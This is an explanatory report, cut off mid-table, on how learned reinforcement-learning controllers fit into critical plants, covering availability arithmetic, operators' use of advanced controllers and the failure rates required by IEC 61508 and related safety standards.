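# Availability and operator understanding: what critical plants require of learned controllers

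## What is a learned controller, and where does it sit in a critical plant?

A learned controller is a controller whose rule for acting comes from training, on plant data or in a simulator, rather than from an engineer's design. Most recent ones come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Researchers have tried them on processes including chemical reactors, building cooling and water treatment. Many such plants run day and night, and their owners need any controller to keep working. They also need the people responsible for the plant to understand the controller well enough to notice when it goes wrong and take over in time. These needs are connected, since operators tend to switch off what they do not understand, and a controller that frequently stops leaves them to run a plant they have not been controlling.

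Conventional control consists of fixed logic, PID loops and model predictive control, all of which engineers design by hand. A learned controller either replaces some of these or sits on top of them.

### One loop in one tower

A distillation tower separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The light part rises as vapour and leaves at the top, and the heavy part collects at the bottom. The raffinate splitter at BP's Texas City refinery, a tower 170 feet (52 metres) tall, is a convenient example because its controls are unusually well documented as a result of an accident there in 2005. A level transmitter near the base measured the depth of liquid and sent the reading to the control room. A pump drew heavy product off the bottom, returned part of it to the tower through a furnace, and sent the rest to storage through a valve. In automatic mode, a controller opened or closed that valve to keep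 the level at a target value, called the setpoint. The operating procedure called for a setpoint of 50% of the transmitter's range, about 2 metres of liquid.

The usual rule for moving such a valve is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. With e for the gap between the measured level and the setpoint, the valve opening u is

u = u₀ + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

where u₀ is the normal opening. Suppose the level reads 54% and Kp is 2. The proportional term opens the valve by a further 8 percentage points. If the feed to the tower has gone up for good, that term alone leaves the level sitting somewhat too high, because the extra opening lasts only as long as the error does. The integral term adds up the error over time and keeps pushing until the error is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the level is moving. An engineer tunes the loop by choosing the three gains K, and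 a badly tuned loop swings or responds too slowly.

Most controllers in the chemical industry are of this kind. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains that most processes run close to a steady state, where a simple linear approximation is often good enough. PID does worse on strongly nonlinear processes that have no steady state in the required operating range. Engineers also stack loops in cascade control, where a slow outer loop computes the setpoint of a fast inner one. For instance, a level controller sets a target flow, and a flow controller moves the valve to reach it.

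In model predictive control (MPC), a solver uses a model of the process to predict how levels, temperatures and flows would respond to different sequences of moves. It picks the sequence that best meets the control objective while staying inside the limits. The controller carries out only the first move, then measures again and solves the problem afresh, say once a minute. An MPC on the tower could weigh furnace heat, feed and outlet flow together, whereas a PID loop works from its one measurement. But someone has to build and maintain the model, and the solver needs a good deal of computation while the plant runs.

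### The layers above the loop

The PID formula usually runs in a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, or in a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers with shared operator screens. Both connect to sensors and valves through input/output units, and usually to other plant computers over a local network, according to *Industrial Process Control Systems*, a teaching article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE).

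Engineers commonly sort this equipment into levels using the Purdue Model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at each level. "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment.

| Level | Equipment | On the tower | Examples of AI use |
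|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | Level transmitter, outlet valve | Source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | The level loop | Small pre-trained models, e.g. for anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2: local supervision | DCS, operator screens | The board where the operator enters 50% | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives, production systems | Years of logged levels and flows | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
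| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Production planning | Workflow tools, language models, AI agents |

In practice levels 1 and 2 overlap, since a DCS often does both jobs. Nearly all the examples are of prediction and detection. A trained policy that controls a process would sit at level 1 if it moves the valve, or level 2 if it changes the setpoint.

The safety system is separate from these layers. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it shuts the process down or makes it safe when a measurement passes a limit, whatever the controller is doing. On a tower, it might be a high-level switch that cuts off the feed. Standards set numerical failure-rate targets for such equipment. Because of this separation, a bad learned policy may spoil product or stop the unit, but it has no control over the equipment that protects against an explosion.

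### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning describes the control problem in terms of state, action and reward. For the tower, the state would be the current level, temperatures and flows, perhaps with some recent history because the process responds with a delay. The action is a new valve opening or setpoint. The reward is a score defined by an engineer, which is high when the level is near 50%, lower when the furnace burns more fuel, and very low near a limit. The policy is the function that turns states into actions, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximize reward over time.

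Process engineers often turn the sign round and minimise a cost. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the aim for a plant that runs indefinitely as

minimise E[ Σ γᵗ · φ(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁) ]

Here x is the state, u the action, φ the cost of one step, and γ a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight. E is the average over the possible random outcomes of the process. The sum includes later steps as well as the next one because an action with a low immediate cost can lead to high costs later.

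A toy reactor from the same survey shows how an algorithm handles that. From medium temperature, the action "high coolant flow" brings the reactor to low temperature with 90% probability and changes nothing with 10% probability. If low temperature is the target, each step carries a penalty of 1, and γ is 1 for simplicity, then the expected total penalty V of always choosing high coolant flow satisfies V = 1 + 0.1·V, so V is about 1.11. If a gentler coolant setting succeeds half the time, trying it once and then going back to high flow has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.5 × 1.11, about 1.56, so high flow is the better choice. Many reinforcement learning algorithms do this calculation for states too numerous to list, using a neural network to estimate the penalties from experience.

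Training mostly happens in a simulator, because trial and error on a working tower would mean trying bad valve positions. Over a great many simulated runs, the policy acts, the simulator computes how the process would respond, and the algorithm shifts the network towards actions that turned out well. The quality of the result therefore depends on the simulator. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) notes that calling the trained policy optimal assumes a training environment identical to the plant, which no simulator is. Historical plant data are another source of experience, but they contain few unusual actions because operators rarely took them, so an algorithm can badly misjudge the effects of such actions.

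Limits are also hard to handle. The standard way of adding them to the formula above bounds the average amount of violation, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still exceed the maximum temperature in some runs. According to Bloor and colleagues, process plants typically need limits that hold at every step, during training as well as afterwards. Limits are easier to handle in MPC because its solver takes them as explicit conditions.

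Engineers usually freeze the policy before use, so the network's weights stop changing and the plant runs on a fixed function from measurements to actions. Popular accounts, such as Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), often describe systems that continuously update their policy, though the deployment path in that article goes from offline training and extensive validation to only "limited online learning". Bloor and colleagues cite an exception, a controller for acidity in open algae ponds that its developers trained on the record of a PID controller and then fine-tuned every day on the real ponds. Freezing the policy ensures that the plant runs the same policy engineers tested, but it also prevents the policy from adapting when the plant changes.

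### Where the learned part can go

In the boldest arrangement, a learned policy controls the valves directly in place of the PID loop, as on a distillation tower at ENEOS Materials in Japan. The network's output then goes straight to the process, subject only to whatever limits engineers put on it. Electronic Design calls this "rarely acceptable" in safety-critical plants.

A policy can instead choose the setpoints and leave the valves to existing loops. On the tower, it might move the level target from 50% to 45%, or lower the temperature target when energy is expensive, and the PID loops would carry out the change. Some researchers put the policy above an MPC, which then enforces the limits. A policy can also tune the PID gains without directly changing valves or setpoints. Lawrence and colleagues describe a laboratory rig in which a learning algorithm on a PC updates the gains of the controller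 that regulates flow into two tanks.

The learned part can also be the model inside a predictive controller. A neural network or another statistical model, fitted to plant data or simulations, supplies the predictions, while the solver, the objective and the limits stay as an engineer wrote them. The controller has no trained policy, because the solver computes each action afresh. An engineer can still read the controller's objective and limits. The weak point is that the predictions may not hold far outside the conditions the data came from.

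Language-model agents differ from all of these. A policy for a tower turns numbers into numbers thousands of times a day for one narrow task. A language model works on text, and its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. An agent uses such a model to direct a series of steps and start actions through other software. CISA finds language models mostly on business networks, and advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They are nevertheless moving closer to the process. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) has language-model agents tune PID controllers, though an ordinary control loop still moves the valve.

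The 2025 survey by Bloor and colleagues puts reinforcement learning at the setpoint layer for well-understood processes, with proven controllers below it keeping the process stable. They see a case for learning the control policy directly from process data where no decent model exists. Overall, they expect success to come more from adding to classical control than from replacing it. This is a judgement about fit, made with few results from working plants, and they report a persistent gap between success in simulation and industrial use. Lawrence and colleagues had found the same gap a year earlier. The few physical trials tended to involve PID tuning and small problems, often a set of connected tanks.

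A learned controller's position in the plant affects availability. If a policy that sets setpoints stops, the loops below it can keep holding the last ones, and the plant keeps running, perhaps less economically. Another system or an operator has to take over the valves if a policy that moves them stops, and on a fast process there may be little time to do so.

### Advisory and closed-loop mode

Any of these controllers can run in either of two modes. In advisory mode, the controller recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. In closed-loop mode, it acts on the plant without anyone approving each action. Advisory mode suits setpoints that change a few times an hour, but not a valve that moves every second, because no one could approve each move in time.

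CISA draws a similar distinction between passive and active AI and urges caution with active AI, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises limiting active control that has no human in the loop and ensuring that any AI-run process can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. Both recommendations assume that someone present knows the state of the plant.

### What operators do

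On a normal shift, the console operator sits in a quiet room. *Controlling Complex Technical Systems* (Kluge, 2014) describes people watching diagrams of pipes and valves, talking softly and occasionally changing a value. The console operator runs the process through the DCS and coordinates everyone else. Field operators walk the plant, take samples, and check whether the sensors are reading correctly. Much of the console work is already outer-loop work of the kind a setpoint policy would do. The operator sets a temperature, automatic loops supply the energy to reach it, and the operator watches the result and adjusts. The aims are to keep the process steady, get good yield and quality using little power, avoid breakdowns, and return to normal quality quickly after a breakdown.

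An upset changes the operator's job within minutes. One fault pushes neighbouring equipment out of its normal range, which sets off more alarms. In a nuclear plant, according to figures Kluge cites, a severe failure can change the status of 500 alarm indicators in the first minute and more than 800 within two minutes. A single warning often means little. The operator may have a thousand detailed displays to search and can lose the overview while doing so. The operator's aims also begin to conflict, because shutting down is the safe course but stops production, while keeping the plant running may help to locate the fault.

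The upset at Texas City on 23 March 2005 was quieter than that. During the restart of the unit, the board operator had put the level valve in manual and closed it, against the procedure. In most of the 19 startups since 2000, operators had filled the tower beyond the range of its level transmitter. The supervisor then left for a family emergency and no one replaced him, so one person was overseeing the restart while also watching other units. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the liquid reached 30 metres, fifteen times the normal level, while the transmitter showed 2.64 metres and falling. A trained policy connected to that transmitter would have received the same reading. The explosion that followed the overfilling killed 15 people and injured 180.

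## How much availability do critical plants demand of a controller?

Availability is the fraction of time a system is able to do its job. A system can run without doing its job, so running time can overstate availability. At Texas City, for example, the level transmitter kept sending a reading while the tower overfilled. Reliability is the probability that a system runs for a stated time without failing. Maintainability is how easily staff can keep it in working order or restore it after a failure. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, groups these properties under dependability and treats availability as the result of the others.

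### The arithmetic

Over a long period, availability is

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where MTBF is the mean running time between failures and MTTR is the mean time to repair. A controller that runs 5,000 hours between failures and takes 4 hours to repair has A = 5,000 / 5,004, or 99.92%. A year has 8,760 hours, so the plant is without the controller for about 7 of them.

A much worse controller can have the same availability. If it fails every 50 hours and restarts in 2.4 minutes, A is still 99.92%, but it fails about 175 times a year instead of once or twice. Each failure hands control to a fallback controller or to an operator who has to work out what is happening.

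The two controllers differ in reliability, the probability of running for a time t without failing. ABB, a maker of industrial control equipment, gives the usual formula as R(t) = e^(−λt), where the failure rate λ is 1/MTBF. The first controller has an 86% chance of running for a month without failing and a 17% chance of running for a year, while the second has practically no chance of lasting a month.

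This formula assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate, whatever the plant is doing. That is a fair approximation for electronics, but probably a poor one for a policy. A frozen policy fails when the plant leaves the conditions of training, for example during a startup, a heatwave or a change of feedstock, rather than from wear, so its failures are likely to come in clusters. An MTBF measured over a year with few such events may therefore be a poor guide to the next year.

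The table converts common availability figures into lost time. The last column gives the MTBF a system would need if every repair took 4 hours.

| Availability | Downtime per year | MTBF needed with 4-hour repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 43.8 hours | 796 hours (33 days) |
| 99.95% | 4.4 hours | 7,996 hours (11 months) |
| 99.995% | 26 minutes | about 80,000 hours (9 years) |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes | about 400,000 hours (46 years) |

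At 99.999% availability, a single 4-hour repair uses up 46 years of allowed downtime. Systems reach this level mostly by recovering within seconds or switching to a backup, because almost no complicated system runs for decades without a fault.

A learned controller also depends on other equipment. If it needs a sensor, a network, a computer and the policy itself, and these fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

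A(total) = A(sensor) × A(network) × A(computer) × A(policy)

A chain of four parts, each available 99.95% of the time, is available 99.80% of the time, or down for 17.5 hours a year. For the chain to reach 99.95%, each part would need about 99.99%. The policy's downtime includes any time when engineers have withdrawn it for retraining, or when the plant is outside its operating envelope and staff will not let the policy act. Redundant units can raise the chain's availability, unless a common-cause failure disables them together.

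The number of sensors matters too, since a policy may read dozens of them. If it needs twenty, each available 99.95% of the time, all twenty are working only 99.0% of the time, so sensor failures alone make the controller unavailable for 87 hours a year. Designers can avoid much of this by training the policy to work with missing readings, but then they have to test it under those conditions.

### Minimums for the North American grid

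Grid operators in North America have explicit yearly minimums for availability. A balancing authority is an organisation that keeps generation and demand matched in one part of the grid. To do this, it mainly uses the area control error (ACE), which is the difference, in megawatts, between the area's actual and scheduled power exchange with its neighbours, corrected for the grid's frequency.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) standard BAL-005-1, *Balancing Authority Control*, requires the system that calculates ACE to be available for at least 99.5% of each calendar year. The frequency meters that feed the calculation must be available for at least 99.95% of the year and accurate to 0.001 Hz. When FERC (2017), the US federal energy regulator, approved the standard, it listed the 99.5% minimum among the changes that would make the calculation more accurate and comprehensive.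 The controller in the worked example, at 99.92% availability, would meet the requirement for the ACE system but not the one for frequency meters.

An annual minimum alone would permit a single outage of almost two days, so a separate NERC rule requires an authority that cannot calculate ACE for more than 30 consecutive minutes to notify its reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider area, within 45 minutes of the start of the outage. The system must also scan its inputs at least every six seconds, which limits how old the data can be. Penalties depend on the size of the shortfall. Availability of 99.45% is a violation of the lowest severity, and availability below 99.2%, or more than about 70 hours of downtime a year, is a severe one.

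Part of the reasoning concerns operators. The standard requires authorities to flag missing or invalid data on the operator's display because "when an operator questions the validity of data, actions are delayed". It gives a similar reason for the six-second scan, which it calls key to an operator's trust in real-time information.

The standard's seven requirements cover only the measurement and calculation of ACE, and none sets a minimum availability for the automatic control that acts on it. The standard gives no reason for choosing 99.5%, beyond stating that ACE must be "sufficiently available". The figure would nevertheless constrain a learned controller that used ACE to direct generators, because such a controller cannot be more available than its input. If an authority only just complied, its learned controller would lack that input for 43.8 hours a year and would need a safe fallback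 for those hours.

### Data-centre tiers

The most widely quoted availability figures for data centres come from the Uptime Institute, an advisory body that sorts sites into four tiers by the design of their power and cooling. Turner, Seader and Brill reported the availability of actual sites in *Tier Classifications Define Site Infrastructure Performance* (2005). Tier I sites, which have a single supply path and no spare components, were available 99.671% of the time, or down for 28.8 hours a year. Tier II sites, which add spare components, were down for 22 hours a year, and Tier III sites, where staff can maintain any component without interrupting the computers, for 1.6 hours. Tier IV sites, which can also withstand an unplanned failure, were down for 0.4 hours. Their availability was 99.995%, still below the 99.999% that customers were asking of their computer systems.

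The Tier IV figure of 99.995% is less reliable than it appears. Turner and colleagues describe it as a five-year average, equivalent to four years without downtime and one at 99.954%, but those five years average 99.991%, which is nearly twice the downtime. They also expected only the top tenth of Tier IV sites to reach 99.995%.

ABB presents the tier percentages as targets, but the Uptime Institute no longer attaches percentages to its tiers. It removed all references to expected yearly downtime in 2009 because the way staff run a site can affect availability so much, no matter how well the site is designed (Uptime Institute, 2021). The institute attributes more than 70% of downtime to human error. In its 2021 survey of nearly 1,000 operators, more than three quarters said their most recent outage had been preventable.

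The current tiers are defined by what a site can withstand. At Tier III, staff must be able to shut down and maintain every component that the computers depend on while the computers keep running. At Tier IV, an equipment failure must not affect the computers. For a learned cooling controller, this would mean that the servers stay cool when engineers take it offline for retraining or when it fails without warning. This requirement is more useful than an availability percentage because engineers can test it by switching the controller off.

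### How long process plants run

For refineries and chemical plants, the length of a run between planned shutdowns is a good indication of how much availability a controller needs. The US Energy Information Administration's *Refinery Outages* (2007) gives 3 to 5 years as a typical interval between major overhauls, called turnarounds. Each lasts about 20 to 60 days, and refiners may schedule smaller shutdowns of 5 to 15 days in between. *Refinery turnarounds 101*, from the American refiners' trade association AFPM, gives the same interval for most US refineries. Some petrochemical sites run longer. SABIC's site at Geleen in the Netherlands has its major shutdown every six years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *SABIC to permanently shutter naphtha cracker in the Netherlands* (2024).

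A refinery unit that shuts down for a 40-day turnaround every four years loses 2.7% of the calendar, so its availability cannot exceed about 97%, a less demanding figure than the grid's. Between turnarounds, however, it is supposed to run continuously for some 34,000 hours. A controller with an MTBF of 5,000 hours would fail about seven times during such a run, and would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of completing it without a failure. The plant therefore has to keep running through controller failures, and engineers have to be able to repair or replace the controller during the run, since any work that requires a shutdown may have to wait years.

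### Plants that can stop and plants that cannot

Most refinery and chemical units can reach a safe state by shutting down, so their owners can give up some availability for safety. Suppose a monitor shuts down a reactor whenever the controller's actions look doubtful, and ten times a year it does so wrongly, losing 12 hours each time. The plant loses 120 hours a year, which lowers its availability by 1.4 percentage points. The owner may well consider this loss worthwhile, because tolerating false alarms lets the monitor use tight limits and catch dangerous situations early.

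This trade has a limit because stopping is also dangerous. The Energy Information Administration notes that emergency shutdowns can present some of the largest safety issues at a refinery, and that a fast shutdown makes mechanical damage more likely. Restarting can also be difficult, and operators sometimes have to shut a unit down several times before it runs steadily. The explosion at Texas City happened during a restart. A monitor that trips too readily can therefore reduce safety even at a plant that can be stopped.

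Stopping is also expensive. One idle unit can force neighbouring units to slow down, since refineries seldom have room to store the material that normally flows between them. Among the Gulf Coast refineries in the agency's sample, gasoline production in the worst outage year between 1999 and 2005 was 8% to 33% lower than in the best year.

On a power grid, the same ten false stops would be ten blackouts. The grid can't be shut down safely, because hospitals and water pumps depend on it. A nuclear reactor can be shut down, but its fuel keeps producing heat, so the cooling has to continue. Losing power or cooling is itself dangerous, so a monitor that flags a possible fault in the learned controller needs a backup to switch to.

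In data centres, cooling has to run for as long as the servers do, but the servers can stop if people are in danger. Turner and colleagues expected even the best Tier IV site to lose power occasionally because of a fire alarm or someone pressing the emergency power-off button. Fire and electrical safety codes make this risk unavoidable, so data centres also give up some uptime for safety.

A critical plant needs continuous control, but the learned controller does not have to provide it. If the learned policy only chooses setpoints, the strict availability requirement applies to the control loops beneath it, and the policy could be off for days. If the policy moves the valves directly on a process that cannot stop, the requirement applies to the policy and its fallback controller together. Few plants would need 99.995% availability from the policy alone.

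### How often operators switch advanced controllers off

The availability formula doesn't account for the operator, who can usually switch an advanced controller off. Engineers capture this by tracking the service factor, the fraction of running time for which a controller is on and in use. Most of the published experience concerns model predictive control, which has run in refineries since around 1980.

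Surveys of advanced controllers report much lower figures than the uptime tables. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites a Shell survey in which the controllers were on for an average of 86% of the time, and a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon in which the average was 77%. In a plant that runs all year, 86% leaves the controller off for about 1,230 hours and 77% for about 2,010. Breakdowns kept the controller in the worked example off for only 7 hours, so hardware that never failed would recover less than 1% of the time lost in either survey.

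According to the same article, a quarter of predictive controllers fail within months of commissioning, and another 40%, with inadequate support and no monitoring, fail within about three years. A further quarter keep working with reduced benefits, and only a tenth, those with adequate support and online monitoring, improve. These numbers are suspiciously round, and the article leads up to a case study of monitoring software. But Kern (2015), in *Multivariable Control Performance*, also calls applications that have "fallen into disuse" a well-known concern that the industry rarely highlights, though he is himself arguing for an alternative form of control that works without detailed models.

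Operators switch controllers off for some good reasons, and when they do, they are doing their job. A heat exchanger may foul or the feed rate may change, so that the controller's model no longer fits the plant. A valve may stick, or an analyser may give bad readings. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) cites a Japanese survey in which 33% of users named dealing with deteriorating performance as a major problem.

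Often, though, operators switch off a controller that is working correctly because they do not understand it. Forbes and colleagues, who worked at Honeywell, Saudi Aramco and the University of British Columbia, give an example from a paper machine. Two steam pressures control the moisture of the paper at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and the second steam pressure reaches its limit. With two separate loops, the first moisture returns to target and the second stays off. The predictive controller instead lets the first moisture fall below its target, because that brings the second one closer. To an operator used to single loops, this looks like an overreaction. This system has only two inputs and two outputs, and industrial ones can be far larger.

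According to the same paper, an operator may switch the controller off each time this happens and possibly leave it off for the rest of the shift. If an operator turns a controller off four hours into a 12-hour shift, the plant loses eight hours of its use, more than it loses to breakdowns in a year in the worked example. If this happens once a week, the service factor falls to about 95% even if nothing breaks. Displays have probably not helped, since Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, found that operators of predictive controllers were working from tables of numbers.

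In *Switching off*, Boder draws on 39 years in industrial technology, and he now runs a consultancy that sells advanced control. He has met operators coming on shift who had never seen the controller, because they had been on leave during the training or normally worked outside on the plant. He thinks it quite reasonable for them to switch it off. Operators also tend to switch off all of a large controller when they have a problem with one part of it. Some prefer to run the unit themselves.

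The service factor also misses the fault Boder has seen most often, which is operators narrowing the limits within which a predictive controller may move each flow or temperature. At one refinery they had done this gradually, over many variables, until the controllers had no room left to optimise anything. Such a controller does almost nothing but still counts as fully in use. A few sites prevent this by locking the limits, but then an operator who dislikes what the controller is doing can only switch it off.

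The best evidence that operators' understanding matters comes from Saudi Aramco, which had more than 100 predictive controllers at 20 facilities. Forbes and colleagues report "clearly superior" use at sites where operators attended basic training and talked regularly with the engineers. They give no numbers, and sites that train their operators well may also maintain their valves well, so training may not explain the whole difference. The survey averages also do not separate the effects of confusion from those of breakdowns or bad models. The evidence supports the claim that poor understanding lowers the service factor, but does not show by how much.

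### What carries over to learned controllers

The mechanism should carry over to learned controllers, because a setpoint policy has much in common with a predictive controller. It moves several variables at once, pushes the process towards its limits to save money, depends on a representation of the plant that goes out of date, and makes moves an operator would not have made. As with predictive control, there is usually an older control layer underneath, so switching the policy off is an easy choice.

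Operators may find a learned policy harder to work with than a predictive controller in some respects. A predictive controller forecasts how the process will move, and a display can show that forecast. A policy outputs only the next action unless someone builds a separate predictor. Engineers often choose simple models for predictive control so that non-specialists can judge whether a delay or a response looks plausible. Non-specialists can't check the weights of a neural network in this way. According to Kern, engineers also detune almost every predictive controller after installation until it behaves as the operating crew expects. To adjust a frozen policy, they would have to restrict its output or retrain it.

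A policy might do better than a predictive controller in other ways. Predictive controllers mostly use linear models, and Boder lists strongly nonlinear behaviour among the reasons they perform badly and end up switched off. A policy trained across the whole operating range could avoid this problem if the simulator was good. Developers can also include sticking valves and faulty analysers in the training.

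These percentages do not transfer to learned controllers. They describe a mature technology as it stood around 2006, with thousands of installations, mostly in refining and petrochemicals. Learned controllers have run in few plants, usually with their developers close at hand, and there seems to be no comparable survey of them. The Oil & Gas Journal reports that a typical early predictive control project delivered what it had promised at completion, but that several months after the project team had moved on, the controller might no longer be in service. A service factor from a learned controller's first few months would therefore be weak evidence of how much operators will use it in its third year.

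## What failure rates do safety standards demand, and do they admit learned components?

A controller that operators switch off costs the plant money but seldom hurts anyone. Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that people rely on to prevent harm, and its targets apply only to dangerous failures. For example, a valve may be meant to cut off the feed to a vessel when the pressure gets too high. If it closes by mistake once a month, the plant loses production, but the vessel is still protected. The dangerous failure is for the valve to stick open unnoticed, because production continues normally but the valve can't cut off the feed when the pressure rises.

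*Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses "availability" in a different sense from the uptime tables. For a safety system, it means readiness to act when needed, so the stuck valve is not available at all. Engineers usually express this readiness as a probability of failure on demand.

### The four integrity levels

The main standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998. Makers of safety equipment certify their products against it. IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants and is written for their owners and system integrators. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that engineers analyse the risk, compare it with the risk they are prepared to accept, and choose one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) based on the reduction needed.

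Each level has two ranges. For functions needed no more than once a year, such as most emergency shutdowns, the range gives the probability that the function fails when called on. For functions needed more often or continuously, it gives the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
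| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

A level applies to a complete safety function, such as "close the feed valve above 12 bar". Slides from an ISA (2024) safety event give the example of a pressure vessel, where pressure sensors, a programmable safety controller and a shutdown valve perform the function together. All three have to work, so their failure probabilities roughly add up, and a very good controller can't compensate for a poor valve.

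An ordinary control system is below this scale. Under IEC 61511, a plant may not assume that such a system has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure every 11 years. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, calls this probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. If a plant claims a lower rate, the control loop becomes a safety function and has to meet the requirements for one. HSE uses the same limit.

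Another limit applies when something other than the controller causes an upset and the controller might correct it. Suppose a blocked outlet makes the pressure rise, and the controller responds by cutting the feed. According to Kenexis, the plant may count this response as reducing the risk by at most a factor of 10. A learned controller that handled 999 of 1,000 simulated blockages would still get credit for handling only nine in ten. The standard also limits how many times the plant can count the control system in one accident scenario.

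### Sharing the work on a pressure hazard

Suppose a vessel could burst if its pressure controller failed with the feed open, and the owner will accept a burst at most once in 100,000 years. Four things determine whether the plant meets that target.

The controller fails dangerously 0.088 times a year, the best figure the standard allows. An alarm then alerts the operator. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system an operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, so 0.0088 upsets a year get past the operator. The safety system has to stop nearly all of these. To reach 0.00001 a year, it may fail on demand at most

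0.00001 / (0.088 × 0.1) = 0.0011

or about once in 880 demands, which is near the strict end of SIL 2. The fourth factor is independence. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail separately. If the controller, alarm and safety system all read the same pressure transmitter, one bad transmitter defeats all of them.

The safety system provides most of the risk reduction here, but the overall rate of dangerous failures still depends on the controller. If a learned policy failed dangerously once a year, the safety system could fail at most once in 10,000 demands, which is the most demanding end of SIL 3. Plant designers try hard to avoid such a requirement. Kenexis advises against designing any single function to SIL 4 or even SIL 3, and prefers to spread the risk reduction over several different kinds of protection.

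A policy that failed every month would be worse still. If the operator caught nine upsets in ten, the safety system would have to act 1.2 times a year, often enough for its failure limit to be set per hour. That limit would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, at the strictest end of SIL 4. A sensible owner would fix the controller or take it out of service rather than try to buy such a safety system.

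How well operators understand the controller also affects the failure rate required of the safety system. If its behaviour confused them so much that they missed half the upsets instead of a tenth, the safety system would be allowed to fail no more than once in about 4,400 demands, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The lowest failure probability HSE accepts for operators is one in a hundred, and only where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. An owner who claims a probability below one in ten must treat the alarm and the operator as a safety system with its own integrity level.

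Under these calculations, the reliability required of the controller is fairly low. It may fail more often than once in 1,000 years, and the owner could not claim a rate that low for an ordinary controller anyway. The lowest failure rate the owner may claim is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the owner cannot automatically claim it for a new policy. HSE expects designers to consider how often and in what ways a control system fails whenever its failures put extra demands on the safety system. For a policy with a short record, a cautious engineer would assume a higher failure rate and compensate elsewhere.

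### Why a design fault has no failure rate

The safety system's number rests on failure rates for hardware. Suppose shutdown valves of a certain type stick open once in 100 years of service on average, and staff test each one every year. A valve that sticks does so, on average, halfway between tests, and stays stuck for six months before anyone finds out. Its average probability of failure on demand is therefore

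(1/100 per year) × (1/2 year) = 0.005

This is more than four times what the pressure example allows for the whole safety function. Testing every month would bring it down to about 0.0004. Fitting two valves in series would also help, since either could stop the flow. If the valves failed independently, the pair would fail about 3 times in 100,000 demands. If one failure in ten had a common cause, such as dirt in the line jamming both valves, the figure would be about 5 in 10,000, most of it from common-cause failures.

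A design fault behaves differently. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, repeats IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a certain cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. If a programmer types 21 bar instead of 12, every copy of the program has the fault from the first day. The program's failure rate then depends on how often the pressure goes above 12 bar, and a yearly test at 25 bar will never reveal the fault.

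IEC 61508 handles design faults mainly by prescribing methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing software. These methods become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. Following them doesn't prove that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but it is the best evidence engineers have agreed on for software they can't test exhaustively.

Random hardware failures are probably a smaller problem for a trained policy than errors in what it learned. TR 5469 cites research showing that deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to random hardware errors such as a flipped bit. But a pressure policy trained on ten years of plant data in which the outlet never blocked would handle a blockage correctly only by luck. This is a systematic fault, present in every copy of the policy. Running the policy on two computers protects against the failure of one computer, but not against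 faults in the policy, because both copies share them (a common-cause share of 100%).

### Where the prescribed methods stop fitting

TR 5469 compares the software methods in IEC 61508 with how developers build AI systems. The Indian edition, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reproduces the whole text, and its annex shows that many of the methods still work for AI systems. Developers can test a network from the outside, simulate the process, keep files under version control and analyse the effects of a change. Other methods were designed for logic written by a person.

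| Method in IEC 61508 | Purpose in ordinary software | Fit with a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Testing from the outside | Compare outputs with the specification | Applies |
| Coding standards, restricted languages | Keep the logic simple and readable | Apply to the supporting code, very difficult for the model |
| Testing every branch | Make sure no part of the logic goes untested | Networks typically have no branches, and covering the possible inputs is hard |
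| Limits on module size | Keep each part small enough to understand | Engineers must count nodes, layers and connections instead of lines |
| Formal verification | Prove a property mathematically | Possible to some extent, hardly for a whole AI system |

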